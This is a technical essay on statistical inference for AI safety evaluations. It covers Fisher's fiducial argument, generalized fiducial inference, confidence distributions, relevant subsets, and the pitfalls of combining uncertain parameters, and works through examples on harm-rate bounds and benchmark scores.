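Fisher's formula covers one statistic and one parameter. *On Generalized Fiducial Inference* (Hannig, 2009) extends the idea to almost any sampling model by starting from an equation instead of a pivot. The equation gives the data as a function of the parameter and random noise whose distribution is fully known. The analyst puts in the observed data, draws noise from that distribution, solves for the parameter, and repeats this many times. The solutions form the generalized fiducial distribution.

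Suppose an AI agent fails at a constant average rate and its first failure comes after 10 hours. The time to failure equals the agent's mean time between failures, θ, multiplied by a noise term U that follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. Solving for θ gives θ = 10/U. U exceeds 3.00 in 5% of draws and is below 0.051 in another 5%, so the middle 90% of the solutions runs from 3.3 to 195 hours. The interval is wide because one failure provides little information about an agent's reliability.

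Redrawing the noise is another form of the disputed step. The test that gave 10 hours had one particular value of U, which nobody saw. Hannig says openly that the fiducial argument consists of replacing this fixed noise in the true relation with fresh random noise.

With more observations than parameters, most draws of the noise don't fit the data for any parameter value. Suppose two teams independently estimate the same accuracy, each with an error of standard deviation 3.7 points, and obtain 58% and 62%. A pair of drawn errors fits only if subtracting them from 58 and 62 leaves the same accuracy, so the second error must be exactly 4 points larger than the first. The analyst keeps only such pairs. The accuracies they imply follow a normal distribution with mean 60% and standard deviation 2.6 points, as a standard analysis of the average would also give.

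Hannig identifies three places where choices enter:

- Different equations can produce data with the same distribution and still lead to different fiducial distributions. Where the physical process is known, as in much laboratory measurement, he advises using the equation that describes it. For a single parameter that moves the data steadily in one direction, Dawid shows that the details of the equation make no difference.
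- An equation can have a whole range of solutions for one draw of noise. This typically happens with counts, and the analyst must then pick a point in the range.
- The condition that a solution exists can have probability zero, as it does for the two teams, because two continuous errors never differ by exactly 4. The analyst has to say what "nearly" means. If the two implied accuracies must have a difference close to 0, the mean is 60%. If they must have a ratio close to 1, larger accuracies get slightly more weight and the mean is 60.1%. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer either.

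For continuous data, the fiducial density of a parameter θ has the form of Bayes' theorem. Murph, Hannig and Williams (2023), in *Introduction to Generalized Fiducial Inference*, write it as proportional to f(y | θ) × J(y, θ), where f is the probability density of the data y and J measures how strongly the data respond to a change in θ when the noise is held fixed. J takes the place of the prior but, unlike a prior, usually depends on the data.

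Coverage has been proved for only some of the problems the method can handle. Dawid shows that, for one parameter and under conditions like Fisher's, a one-sided fiducial limit is exactly a confidence limit. The joint distribution for a normal mean and variance also gives exact intervals. For the general method, Hannig proves that coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow, under certain conditions, and relies on simulation for small samples. Murph and colleagues call their intervals approximate mainly because coverage need not be exact. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 observations from a normal distribution with four variables, their 95% intervals for the variances and covariances contained the true values between 94.6% and 95.9% of the time. These results are good, but the model was smooth and matched the process that generated the data, so they offer little reassurance about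 an evaluation with four harmful answers and unknown clustering.

### Two distributions for 3 harmful answers in 50

Fisher noted in 1930 that his argument applied only to continuous statistics, so it doesn't cover a count of harmful answers, which has no continuous pivot. He thought this might be why earlier writers, who mostly worked with counts, had overlooked the argument. Hannig's method can handle counts, and applying it shows why Fisher's argument fails for them.

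Each of the 50 answers gets its own noise term, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and is harmful if that number is below the rate θ. Each answer is then harmful with probability θ, matching the sampling model. If exactly 3 answers were harmful, exactly 3 of the numbers lie below θ, so θ must lie between the third and fourth smallest of the 50 numbers. Each new draw of the noise therefore gives a range of possible rates rather than a single rate.

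The lower end of this range is the third smallest of 50 uniform numbers, so it follows a Beta(3, 48) distribution. The upper end is the fourth smallest and follows Beta(4, 47). Always picking the lower end gives Beta(3, 48) as the distribution for θ, and always picking the upper end gives Beta(4, 47). The data and the sampling model provide no reason to choose one over the other.

The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval takes each limit from whichever of these two distributions makes the interval wider. The third smallest number is at or below θ exactly when at least 3 of the 50 numbers are, so the probability that a Beta(3, 48) variable is at most θ equals the probability of 3 or more harmful answers at rate θ. The lower limit is the θ at which this probability is 2.5%, which is the 2.5% point of Beta(3, 48), or 1.3%. Similarly, the fourth smallest number exceeds θ exactly when at most 3 of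 the numbers are at or below θ. The upper limit is the θ at which the probability of 3 or fewer harmful answers is 2.5%, which is the 97.5% point of Beta(4, 47), or 16.5%.

| Distribution for the rate after 3 in 50 | Central 95% | Probability of a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end every time, Beta(3, 48) | 1.3% to 13.7% | 89% |
| Upper end every time, Beta(4, 47) | 2.2% to 16.5% | 75% |
| Either end with probability one half | 1.5% to 15.5% | 82% |
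| Flat prior, for comparison, Beta(4, 48) | 2.2% to 16.2% | 76% |

Hannig recommends tossing a fair coin at each draw to choose between the two ends, because this did well in his simulations. *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference* (Cui and Xie, 2021) describes a half-corrected distribution, which averages the two curves. Both methods give the same distribution, shown in the third row of the table.

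Choosing between the lower and upper ends of the range by coin toss gives shorter intervals than Clopper and Pearson's, but without their guarantee of at least 95% coverage. With 50 independent answers, the central 95% interval contains a true rate of 1% in 99% of tests, but a true rate of 6% in only 93%. The loss matters most when a test finds no harmful answers. The lower end of the range is then always zero, and the upper end follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, where n is the number of answers. For 520 answers, the 95% point of this upper distribution is 0.57%, the same as the zero-event bound. The coin toss puts half of the probability on a rate of exactly zero, which lowers the bound to 0.44%. If the true rate is just above 0.44%, about 10% of tests find no harmful answers, so the 95% bound falls below the true rate about twice as often as it should. An evaluator certifying the absence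 of a rare harm should use the upper distribution alone.

Another option is to leave the gap open. In Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory, a draw counts in favour of a statement only if the statement holds for every value in the range. After 3 harmful answers in 50, the statement "the rate is below 10%" is true with probability 75%, false with probability 11% and undecided with probability 14%. Hannig finds the approach honest but prefers to settle the undecided part, because a single distribution is easier for practitioners to interpret. The undecided 14% seems worth reporting for a release decision, because it shows how much probability the count leaves open and an analyst would otherwise assign by convention.

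Fisher made the data continuous by adding randomness to the experiment, and W. L. Stevens worked out this method for the binomial distribution in 1950. Randomization can make the probability statements exact, but two evaluators who see the same 3 harmful answers can then report different limits, which few regulators would accept.

Hannig shows that the choice between the ends stops mattering as the sample grows, but it can still matter in a large sample when the harm is rare. After 300 harmful answers in 5,000, the two distributions have means of 6.00% and 6.02%. After 3 harmful answers in 5,000, the means are 0.06% and 0.08%, so the second is a third larger than the first. This relative gap depends on the number of harmful answers, so a larger test shrinks it only if it produces more of them.

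### The same curve as a confidence distribution

An evaluator who rejects Fisher's disputed step can still use his curve by making the weaker claim that it is a confidence distribution. Cui and Xie define a confidence distribution as a function H of the data and the parameter that meets two conditions. First, for any fixed data set, H rises from 0 to 1 across the parameter values, as a cumulative distribution does. Second, over repeated tests, the value of H at the true parameter is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second condition ensures that limits read from the curve at any level have their stated coverage.

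Fisher's 1 − F(r; ρ) meets both conditions. It meets the second because F(r; ρ) is a pivot. In the correlation example, the height of the curve at 0.765 is 5%. If the curve is a fiducial distribution, this is the probability that ρ is below 0.765. If it is a confidence distribution, the 5% means that a one-sided 95% interval starts at 0.765, and that intervals made in this way miss the true value in 5% of samples.

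On the weaker reading, the 9% for the benchmark is a p-value. If the true accuracy were exactly 65%, about 9% of repetitions would score 60% or lower. This is useful when a promise depends on a 65% threshold, but it isn't the probability that the threshold has been crossed. The curve's median also serves as a point estimate, since it lies above the true value as often as below it. The curve gives intervals at every confidence level, so an evaluator who publishes it doesn't have to guess whether readers want 90% or 99%.

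For counts, Cui and Xie use the two beta curves as a pair. Upper limits from Beta(4, 47) and lower limits from Beta(3, 48) have at least their stated coverage. Coverage may fall below the stated level if the curves are swapped, with upper limits taken from Beta(3, 48) and lower limits from Beta(4, 47). The half-corrected curve meets the definition only approximately, in large samples.

The weaker reading also rules out some calculations that would be routine with a real probability distribution. Zabell gives the example of a normal mean with a known standard error. The fiducial distribution for the mean has exact coverage, but the distribution it implies for the square of the mean does not. The same is true for the size of a change between two model versions. Suppose the measured harm rates of two versions are identical and the difference has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The fiducial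 distribution for the difference is centred on zero, but 95% of it lies more than 0.06 points from zero. An evaluator who treats it as an ordinary probability distribution would report with 95% probability that the versions differ by at least 0.06 points. This calculation gives a lower limit above zero whatever the two tests show, so if the versions are equally harmful, the report is wrong in every repetition. Calculations that combine several uncertain parameters have the same problem.

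### Why Fisher required all the information

One parameter can have many pivots, and they give different distributions. Fisher (1935), in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, illustrates this with the mean of a normal population whose spread is unknown. The usual pivot, Student's t, divides the error in the sample mean by its estimated standard error, which is calculated from the squared deviations. An analyst could estimate the spread from the absolute deviations instead. The distribution of the resulting ratio would still depend only on the sample size, so the ratio would also be a pivot and its limits would have exact coverage. But it would give a different distribution for the mean from the same data.

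Discarding data has the same effect. Suppose the model scores 60% on the 100 benchmark items but 54% on the first 50. The standard error for 50 items is 5.2 points, so the first half gives a fiducial distribution centred on 54%, with about 2% of it above 65%. The full set gives 9%. These numbers contradict each other if both are probabilities that the same accuracy exceeds 65%, but not if they are confidence statements, because each then describes how often a different procedure errs.

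Fisher therefore required the statistic to use all the relevant information in the sample. A statistic is sufficient if, once it is known, the rest of the data adds no information about the parameter. For 50 independent answers with the same probability of harm, the number of harmful answers is sufficient because their order adds no information about that probability. In the normal example, the sample mean and the squared deviations are jointly sufficient. Using the absolute deviations instead would be like discarding some of the observations and presenting the rest as the full sample.

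Fisher thought Neyman's theory had lost this safeguard and so allowed many inconsistent statements. According to Zabell, Fisher did not claim that those statements were false. In 1934 he accepted that limits based on inefficient estimates are true, so long as readers understand that they are not the whole truth. His requirement is also stricter than fixing the procedure in advance, because it would rule out the half-sample even if the developer had planned to use it.

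The requirement doesn't always determine a single distribution. When answers to related prompts are correlated, the number of harmful answers is no longer a sufficient statistic, because how they cluster is also informative. There may be no single number that captures all the relevant information, and without one, Fisher's one-statistic argument can't be used.

### When a fiducial distribution is a Bayesian posterior

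In 1958 Dennis Lindley showed that, under smoothness conditions, Fisher's distribution could also have come from Bayes' theorem if and only if the data and the parameter can each be put on new scales that make the problem a location problem (*Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, 2020). In a location problem, changing the parameter shifts the distribution of the data without altering its shape. The matching prior is flat on the parameter's new scale.

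A short calculation shows why. For data x and parameter θ, the fiducial density is −∂F/∂θ. The posterior density is π(θ) × ∂F/∂x divided by m(x), where π is the prior and m(x) is the overall density of the data, which makes the total equal to one. If the two densities are equal for every x and θ, then

−(∂F/∂θ)/π(θ) = (∂F/∂x)/m(x).

If we replace θ with τ, where dτ/dθ = π(θ), and x with u, where du/dx = m(x), the equation becomes −∂F/∂τ = ∂F/∂u. F therefore depends only on u − τ, so τ is a location parameter for u, and its prior is flat.

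The benchmark score is already a location problem, so its fiducial distribution equals the posterior from a flat prior on accuracy, ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%. The agent's time to failure becomes a location problem when we take logarithms, because log time equals log θ plus noise. Its fiducial distribution is therefore the posterior from a prior that is flat on log θ. In the count example, Beta(3, 48) and Beta(4, 47) are also posteriors, from priors proportional to 1/θ and 1/(1 − θ). The first of these priors is flat on log θ, which is why the log-flat prior in the table of priors gave the same interval as Beta(3, 48), 1.3% to 13.7%. None of these priors is a proper probability distribution, because each has an infinite total.

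Fisher required that the data be uninformative about the pivot. Dawid reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking made this condition more precise by requiring the likelihood, written in terms of the pivot, to have the same shape whatever the data. With one parameter, this holds only in location problems. So the disputed step is best justified in exactly the problems where, by Lindley's result, a Bayesian with a flat prior would reach the same numbers. Leonard Savage had called the fiducial argument an attempt to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs, and in these problems it does give a Bayesian answer without using a prior.

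Fisher objected that flat priors depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a location problem, the sampling model determines the scale, which answers part of his objection but adds no knowledge about the agent. Someone who has watched a hundred similar agents fail within a day has good reason to doubt the fiducial distribution's upper limit of 195 hours, whichever argument produced it.

Outside location problems, Fisher's distribution for a single parameter matches no Bayesian posterior, and many took this as a decisive objection. Fraser calls the objection rather hollow. He argues that Bayesian analyses with default priors face the same main criticisms as fiducial ones and typically lack the confidence property as well. This is a convincing defence of the limits, whose coverage never depended on agreement with Bayes. It is weaker for fiducial probability, because similar faults in default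 priors do not justify treating the pivot's distribution as unchanged once the data are known.

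## Judging whether the confidence level applies to the observed interval

A 95% confidence level is a procedure's average success rate over all the samples it could be applied to. An evaluator has only one of those samples, and may be able to see that it is of a kind for which the procedure succeeds less often. Suppose a procedure's intervals contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests overall, but in only 90% of small tests. An evaluator who knows that this test was small has no good reason to attach 95% confidence to its interval. The disputed step in the fiducial argument has the same weakness, because an evaluator can sometimes tell from the data that the error no longer has its original distribution.

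### Fisher's three requirements

In *The Nature of Probability*, Fisher gave three requirements for a correct probability statement. There must be a measurable reference set (his term for a reference population), the case in question must belong to it, and it must be impossible to recognize a relevant subset, meaning a part of the set with a different frequency.

His example is a gambler who has bet that a die will show a one. The gambler can recognize throws made on a Friday, but ones are no more common on Fridays, so that subset is not relevant. Throws that show an odd number are very relevant, since a third of them are ones, but the gambler can't recognize them before the die lands. He then hires a student with a supposed gift of precognition, who nudges him when a one is coming. If a third of the throws with a nudge are ones, the subset is both recognizable and relevant, and the gambler's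 probability after a nudge is one third. If the student turns out to have no gift, the probability returns to one sixth.

Fisher called the third requirement a postulate of ignorance. A deductive conclusion that follows from some of the axioms holds whatever the other axioms are, but when a conclusion is uncertain, a fact that the reasoner left out could change the probability or remove the uncertainty.

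Fisher had not always required this. In 1935 he wrote that a fiducial distribution was true of "the aggregate of all samples without selection", which is close to Neyman's view. Zabell traces the change to the statistician Maurice Bartlett, who objected in 1936 that Fisher's method for comparing two means had the wrong error rate in repeated samples from the same populations. Fisher changed his defence from one reply to the next. By 1939 he was arguing that unobserved samples have no bearing on what one may infer from the observed ones. In 1945 he called Neyman's criterion of repeated sampling an "intrusive axiom", and in 1956 he replaced it with the requirement that there be no recognizable subsets.

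Neyman kept to repeated sampling, in which a visible feature of one sample matters only if the rule takes it into account.

### Two readings of an unknown whole number

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, give an example in which the overall confidence level is clearly wrong for the observed interval. An instrument measures an unknown whole number, θ, and each reading is θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability. The investigator takes two independent readings and reports the interval from the lower to the higher.

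The nine possible pairs of readings are equally probable. The interval misses θ in only two of them, when both readings are too low or both are too high, so its coverage is 7/9, or 78%, whatever θ is.

If the readings are 3 and 5, however, θ must be 4, because no other value of θ could have produced both readings. The interval from 3 to 5 therefore certainly contains θ. If both readings are 3, the interval is the single number 3, which contains θ only if the instrument was exact both times.

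| Readings | Probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by 2 | 2/9 | 100% |
| Differ by 1 | 4/9 | 100% |
| Agree | 3/9 | 33% |

The 78% is the average of these three figures, weighted by their probabilities, and it describes none of the three cases.

The difference between the readings is an ancillary statistic, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the parameter θ. An investigator can learn nothing about θ from the difference alone, but can use it to judge how closely this particular pair pins θ down. The difference also defines relevant subsets in the strict sense. A class of samples is a relevant subset if coverage within it exceeds the stated level by at least some fixed margin at every parameter value, or falls short of it by at least some fixed margin at every parameter value. Requiring this at every parameter value excludes the class that contains only the observed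 data, where coverage is either 100% or zero depending on θ, so an investigator who doesn't know θ learns nothing from it.

Conditioning on an ancillary statistic means calculating coverage only over samples that share its observed value. Here the investigator would report 100% when the readings differ. When both are 3, the investigator could either report 33% for the number 3 or widen the interval to run from 2 to 4, which is certain to contain θ. This is consistent with Neyman's guarantee. A rule with 95% coverage within every class of samples also has 95% coverage overall, because overall coverage is an average of the coverage within each class.

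### A coin toss that sets the number of prompts

Suppose a model's true accuracy is close to 50%, and an evaluator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run 25 prompts or 400. The standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 prompts and 2.5 points with 400. Under the normal approximation, each of the three rules below has 95% coverage over repetitions that include the coin toss.

| Rule | With 25 prompts | With 400 prompts | Average margin |
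|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin for both | ±16.4 points, coverage 90% | ±16.4 points, coverage over 99.9% | 16.4 |
| Shortest average margin | ±17.3 points, coverage 92% | ±6.0 points, coverage 98% | 11.7 |
| Sample size obtained | ±19.6 points, coverage 95% | ±4.9 points, coverage 95% | 12.2 |

The first rule wastes most of the information in a large test and overstates the information in a small one. The second gives the shortest intervals on average for 95% overall coverage, because it allows more errors in small tests, where narrowing the interval saves the most width, and fewer in large ones. An evaluator who ran 25 prompts would therefore claim 95% confidence for an interval that fails 8% of the time in tests of that size. The coin toss carries no information about the model's accuracy, and the evaluator knows how it landed. Only the third rule gives the interval the evaluator would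 have reported if they had planned that number of prompts from the start.

A developer could exploit the difference. Suppose a regulator requires a 95% upper bound on the harm rate below 10%. The developer announces a rule that allows a 9.9% error rate if the coin selects 25 prompts and 0.1% if it selects 400, which averages 5%. The coin selects 25, and all the answers are harmless. The upper bound under this rule is 8.8%, so the model passes, but only because the rule averages in the 0.1% error rate of a 400-prompt test that nobody ran. A 95% bound based on the 25-prompt test alone would be 11.3%, and the model would fail.

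The coin toss adapts a 1958 example by the statistician David Cox, which used two measuring instruments of unequal precision. Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, considers it clear from Cox's example that choosing procedures for their overall performance can be unsound as inference, and says he knows of no sound counter-example to conditioning. The argument for conditioning is strong here because the coin is clearly irrelevant to accuracy. The argument doesn't extend to a sample size that depends on the answers, as when an evaluator stops after a run of harmless ones, because that sample size is not ancillary.

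In real experiments, it can be less clear what counts as a repetition. Barnard (1947) describes an example that Fisher had suggested to him in a letter. An investigator suspects that a bag contains equal numbers of white-flowered and purple-flowered seeds, and plants ten of them. Nine grow, and all nine are white. If a repetition means growing nine plants, the probability that all are white is 1 in 512 when the proportions are equal. If it means planting ten seeds, some repetitions would produce eight or ten plants, and the calculation would need the chance that a seed dies, which the investigator doesn't know.

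If white and purple seeds are equally likely to survive, the investigator learns nothing about their proportions from the number of survivors, and so can condition on there being nine. Likewise, an evaluator who sends ten prompts and loses one answer to a network fault can treat the test as one of nine prompts. This would be a mistake if a safety filter had withheld the answer, because the number of answers would then depend on what the model wrote.

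### A relevant subset for Student's t

Student's t interval estimates the mean of normally distributed measurements whose spread is unknown. In 1956 Fisher used it as an example of a procedure without recognizable subsets. The sample mean and variance contain all the information in the data, and he assumed that nothing was known beforehand, so he saw no way to pick out a class of samples in which the interval had a different probability of containing the true mean. Zabell notes that Fisher asserted this without proving it. Fisher wrote in a letter to Barnard that it could "scarcely be disputed".

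In 1963, Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen found a relevant subset in the simplest case, a 50% interval from two measurements. The interval runs from the smaller measurement to the larger, and it contains the mean half the time because each measurement is equally likely to fall above or below the mean. Their subset consists of pairs whose average is close to zero compared with the difference between them. Within it, coverage is above 51.8% whatever the true mean and spread, according to *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967).

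Brown showed that the effect can be larger. Among pairs whose average is no further from zero than about 1.21 times the difference between the two measurements, coverage is at least two thirds. For example, measurements of 1 and 5 have an average of 3 and a difference of 4, so they meet this condition, and 50% is too low a figure for the interval from 1 to 5. Any other point would work in place of zero if the investigator fixed it in advance. Requiring the difference to be large compared with the average's distance from that point favours wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the mean.

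Brown also proved that Student's t has relevant subsets at every confidence level and every sample size of two or more. This contradicts Fisher's claim about his leading example, and Zabell regards it as a decisive refutation. The confidence level of a t interval is therefore not a correct probability for the observed interval by the standard Fisher set.

The practical effect seems slight. For two measurements, Brown's subset reduces an error rate of α to at most α/(2 − α), so a 95% interval has at least 97.4% coverage within it, and the stated level is cautious there. Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Student's t*, proved that no relevant subset exists in the opposite direction, with coverage below the stated level by some fixed margin at every parameter value. For a 50% interval, the pairs outside Brown's subset have coverage below 50%, because the overall average is 50%. But the shortfall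 shrinks towards zero when the true mean is far from zero compared with the spread, so an investigator can't count on any particular amount. Brown doubts that these results could lead to a better procedure, or that any reasonable procedure for the problem avoids them. An evaluator who uses a t interval for the average of repeated benchmark runs has more reason to worry about whether the runs are independent.

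The problem arises because the spread is also unknown. *On the Nonexistence of Relevant Subsets in Location Models* (Buehler, 1977) considers problems where the only unknown shifts the whole distribution of the data. In these problems, no relevant subset exists if the measurements have a finite mean and the interval is conditioned on the differences between them. A benchmark score with a normal error and a known standard error is such a problem, so its 95% interval has no relevant subset.

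### Confidence that uses the whole likelihood

Pawitan and colleagues prove a more general result. Their method starts from the likelihood, L(θ; y), which is the probability or density of the data y viewed as a function of the parameter. They multiply it by a function c₀(θ), called the implied prior, and rescale the product to obtain the full confidence density:

c(θ) ∝ c₀(θ) × L(θ; y).

This looks like Bayes' theorem, but c₀ does not express anyone's beliefs. The analyst finds c₀ by dividing the confidence density from a suitable statistic by the likelihood from the same statistic. In the example with two readings, c₀ is constant and the likelihood is equal for every value of θ that could have produced the data, so the confidence is divided equally among those values. After readings of 3 and 5, all of it is on 4. After 3 and 3, it is split equally among 2, 3 and 4. Conditioning on the difference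 gave the same figures.

Intervals that hold a fixed share of the full confidence density, such as 95%, have no relevant subsets under the theorem's regularity conditions. The reason is easiest to see when c₀ is a proper prior distribution, a case Robinson proved in 1979. If coverage within some class of samples were at least 96% for every value of θ, averaging over the prior would also give at least 96%. But for each data set in the class, the interval holds exactly 95% of the posterior distribution, so the average must be 95%, and no such class can exist. Pawitan and colleagues extend the result to implied priors that have an infinite total or vary with the data. They prove this by dividing the class into pieces so small that c₀ hardly changes within any of them.

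An interval based on a sufficient statistic, which retains all the information about the parameter, has the stated coverage and no relevant subsets. When the chosen statistic is not sufficient, an ancillary statistic can sometimes supply the missing information, as the difference between the readings did. Conditioning on the ancillary statistic then gives the interval both properties.

Pawitan and colleagues explain the absence of relevant subsets in terms of betting. They call a confidence level epistemic, meaning that it applies to the observed interval, if someone could use it as a betting price without being exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees someone else a profit. Suppose both readings are 3, and an investigator uses the overall confidence level of 78% to price a ticket that pays $1 if θ is 3. A trader sells her the ticket for 78 cents and buys an identical one for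 33 cents in a market whose members have noticed that the readings agree. The trader keeps 45 cents whatever θ turns out to be.

The profit is guaranteed only if the market has many independent players who know the data and the sampling model, and if trading is free. If only two people bet, the trader would profit on average over many bets but could lose any one of them. The investigator could even defend 78 cents as a personal price, as long as she also charged 22 cents for the opposite bet.

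No market of this kind sets prices for the harm rates of AI models, and without one the theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Credible intervals from any proper prior also have no relevant subsets. The developer and the critic, whose priors gave very different intervals for 3 harmful answers in 50, would both meet this standard and still disagree. Pawitan and colleagues accept that without the market price, their result concerns only two people who bet with each other repeatedly. The absence of relevant subsets therefore rules out one criticism of an interval, that a visible feature of the data reveals a consistent bias, but it does not show that the interval's level is the only reasonable one.

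The theorem is also limited to one parameter and continuous data, so it holds for counts of harmful answers only approximately, in large samples. It does not cover Student's t interval, because that interval restricts only the mean and allows the variance to take any positive value. In some problems, different ancillary statistics give different conditional coverages, and then even the imagined market would have no agreed price.

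Many frequentists would reject the aim of applying the confidence level to the observed interval. Mayo, in *Deconstructing the Fisher-Neyman conflict wearing fiducial glasses (continued)*, maintains that fiducial probabilities can properly apply only to the method. The practical advice still holds, because someone who accepts only statements about methods can still prefer a method whose error rate is the same in small tests as in large ones.

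### Checking an evaluation for relevant subsets

Evaluators can look for relevant subsets by simulating tests at several true harm rates, sorting them by a feature that would be visible in a real test, and calculating coverage for each group. Useful features include the number of completed prompts, the number of unrelated scenarios and the mix of topics. In the coin-toss example, this would show 90% coverage in the small tests under the first rule. The check can find a problem only if someone thought to sort by the relevant feature and the simulated sampling model allows for the problem.

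The second restriction matters most when harm rates differ by topic. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent prompts drawn at random from a user log, and 20 of the prompts concern biology. The 95% upper bound on the overall rate is 0.30%. If the sampling model assumes the same rate for every prompt, the bound applies to biology too, and a simulation based on that assumption would not reveal a problem.

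If biology prompts have their own rate, the only direct evidence about it is the 20 clean biology answers, which give a bound of 13.9%. This is compatible with the overall bound of 0.30% because biology makes up about 2% of the prompts, so a biology rate of 13.9% would add only 0.28 percentage points to the overall rate. The 0.30% bound is correct for a prompt drawn at random from the log, but not necessarily for one already known to be about biology.

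In the example with two readings, only the coverage changed. Here the parameter changes too, because the biology rate and the overall rate are different numbers. Fisher's third requirement covers both cases. Like a gambler who feels the nudge and still bets at one in six, a regulator who applies the overall bound to a biology question has recognized a subset and ignored it.

The mix of topics also varies by chance, as the coin toss did. A random draw of 1,000 prompts from a log that is 2% biology contains 20 biology prompts on average, but it could contain only 12. The bound for biology would then be 22.1%, and the evaluator should report that bound even though the plan was expected to yield 20 biology prompts. An evaluator who needs a particular precision for biology can fix the number of biology prompts in advance.

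### Closer classes and fewer data

A narrower class resembles the case of interest more closely but contains fewer answers. The table continues the example with invented numbers for two smaller groups.

| Class of prompts | Clean answers | 95% upper bound on its harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Biology | 20 | 13.9% |
| Virology | 5 | 45.1% |
| One named virus | 1 | 95.0% |

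The bound for a single prompt is almost useless, and narrowing the class further would leave no data at all. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right class the reference class problem. Pawitan and colleagues quote the logician John Venn's 1876 observation that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. They avoid the problem by limiting the relevant information to the observed data and an agreed sampling model. But an evaluator still has to choose that model, including whether biology has its own rate.

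Fisher's distinction between recognizable and relevant subsets helps the evaluator decide which prompts to separate. The evaluator can recognize prompts sent on a Friday but has no reason to expect a different harm rate for them, so separating them would only discard data. Separating biology prompts makes more sense, because safety training may well cover some subjects more thoroughly than others. When every answer is harmless, the evaluator can't tell from the results which topics differ and has to rely on earlier tests or knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

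Harmful answers can provide that evidence. Suppose 3 of the 1,000 answers are harmful and all 3 are in biology. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a harmful answer, the probability that all three would fall among the 20 biology prompts is about 7 in a million. The probability that all three would fall in the same topic, whichever it was, is about 3 in 10,000 if there are 50 topics of equal size. The evaluator should then report biology separately, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 3.2% to 37.9%, because the overall interval of 0.06% to 0.87% doesn't show that the harmful answers are concentrated there.

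A single harmful answer is much weaker evidence. It has to fall in some topic, and if that topic has 20 prompts, its observed rate will be 5%. An evaluator who defines the class after seeing which prompt failed resembles Fisher's gambler, who defines a subset by how the die landed. Choosing the topics before the test avoids this, although bounds that must hold for all the topics at once still need the Bonferroni correction.

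An evaluator can compromise between pooling all topics and separating them completely by assuming a limit on how much they differ. If biology prompts are at most five times as likely as the average prompt to draw a harmful answer, the overall bound of 0.30% implies a bound of 1.5% for biology. That bound depends almost entirely on the assumption. Without it, and with biology at 2% of the prompts, the overall bound implies only that the biology rate is below 15%, slightly worse than the bound from the 20 biology answers. A hierarchical model makes a similar but more flexible assumption by estimating how much topics vary, but a test without harmful answers provides almost no information about that variation.

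Testing more biology prompts would remove the need for such an assumption. With 299 clean answers to independent biology prompts, the bound for biology would fall just below 1%, and with 1,000 it would reach 0.30%. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on the decision. If the decision concerns the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong, the overall rate is the right parameter, and testing biology separately would add little. If it concerns the risk that someone seeking help with a dangerous virus gets that help, the 980 prompts on other subjects are evidence only under an assumption like the fivefold limit, and a developer who relies on them should state that assumption next to the bound.

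## Combining several uncertain parameters into one risk estimate

An evaluation usually measures one parameter at a time, but the risk behind a decision often depends on several. The chance that an AI agent completes a cyberattack depends on its success at every stage, and the yearly damage also depends on how many people attempt one. A natural way to combine the parameters is to turn the interval for each into a distribution, then repeatedly draw a value from each distribution and calculate the risk. Even if every parameter has a valid 95% interval, the resulting interval for the risk can cover the true value more than 99% of the time or almost never.

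### The difference between two means

The best-known example is the Behrens-Fisher problem of comparing the means of two normal populations whose spreads are unknown and may differ. Suppose an evaluator runs each of two versions of a model twice on the same benchmark. Version A scores 59.5% and 60.5%, and version B scores 49.8% and 50.2%. With only two runs, the standard error of a version's mean is half the gap between its scores, and the 95% Student's t interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the mean. The intervals are 60 ± 6.4 for A and 50 ± 2.5 for B. If run-to-run errors are normal, each interval has exactly 95% coverage.

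In 1935 Fisher combined the two fiducial distributions by treating the means as independent draws and subtracting one from the other. This reproduced a solution that W. U. Behrens had published in 1929. With two runs per version, the margins add, so the interval for the difference is 10 ± 8.9.

This interval contains the true difference in 99.6% of repetitions if the two versions are equally variable, and in exactly 95% if one version gives the same score on every run. A 50% interval calculated in the same way contains the true difference in 67% of repetitions when the spreads are equal. Bartlett objected to Fisher's solution because of this mismatch between stated and actual coverage. The size of the mismatch depends on the ratio of the two spreads, which the evaluator does not know.

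An interval from two runs usually misses when the two scores happen to fall close together, which makes the margin far too small. The combined interval adds two margins, so its coverage is too high because it would miss this way only if both pairs of scores fell close together at once. Fisher's calculation does not account for how rarely both gaps are small, because it holds the observed gaps fixed and redraws only the errors relative to them.

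An interval that is too wide is a minor problem in a safety evaluation, and Bernard Welch's approximate method gives coverage close to 95% when each version has ten or more runs. But an interval can also be too narrow.

### The square of a mean

Suppose an evaluator measures a change in a harm rate with normally distributed error and cares only about the size of the change. The evaluator might square every draw from the change's fiducial distribution and take the central 95% of the squares as an interval. This interval is always wrong when the harm rate has not changed, as with the two equally harmful model versions in the section on fiducial distributions. Its coverage is 67% if the true change is a twentieth of a standard error, and settles at 95% only when the true change is several standard errors.

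Squaring makes random errors add up instead of cancelling. If the true change is θ, measurement error raises the average square of the measured change from θ² to θ² + 1. Drawing from the fiducial distribution adds another 1, so the squared draws average θ² + 2.

The excess accumulates when an evaluator adds up squared changes over many topics to measure how much a model's behaviour has shifted. Suppose there are 50 topics and the true change in each is one standard error, so the true total is 50. The squared measurements add up to about 100, and the squared fiducial draws add up to about 150. A typical 95% interval runs from 109 to 196. Fewer than one interval in a thousand would contain the true total, although each of the 50 separate intervals has 95% coverage.

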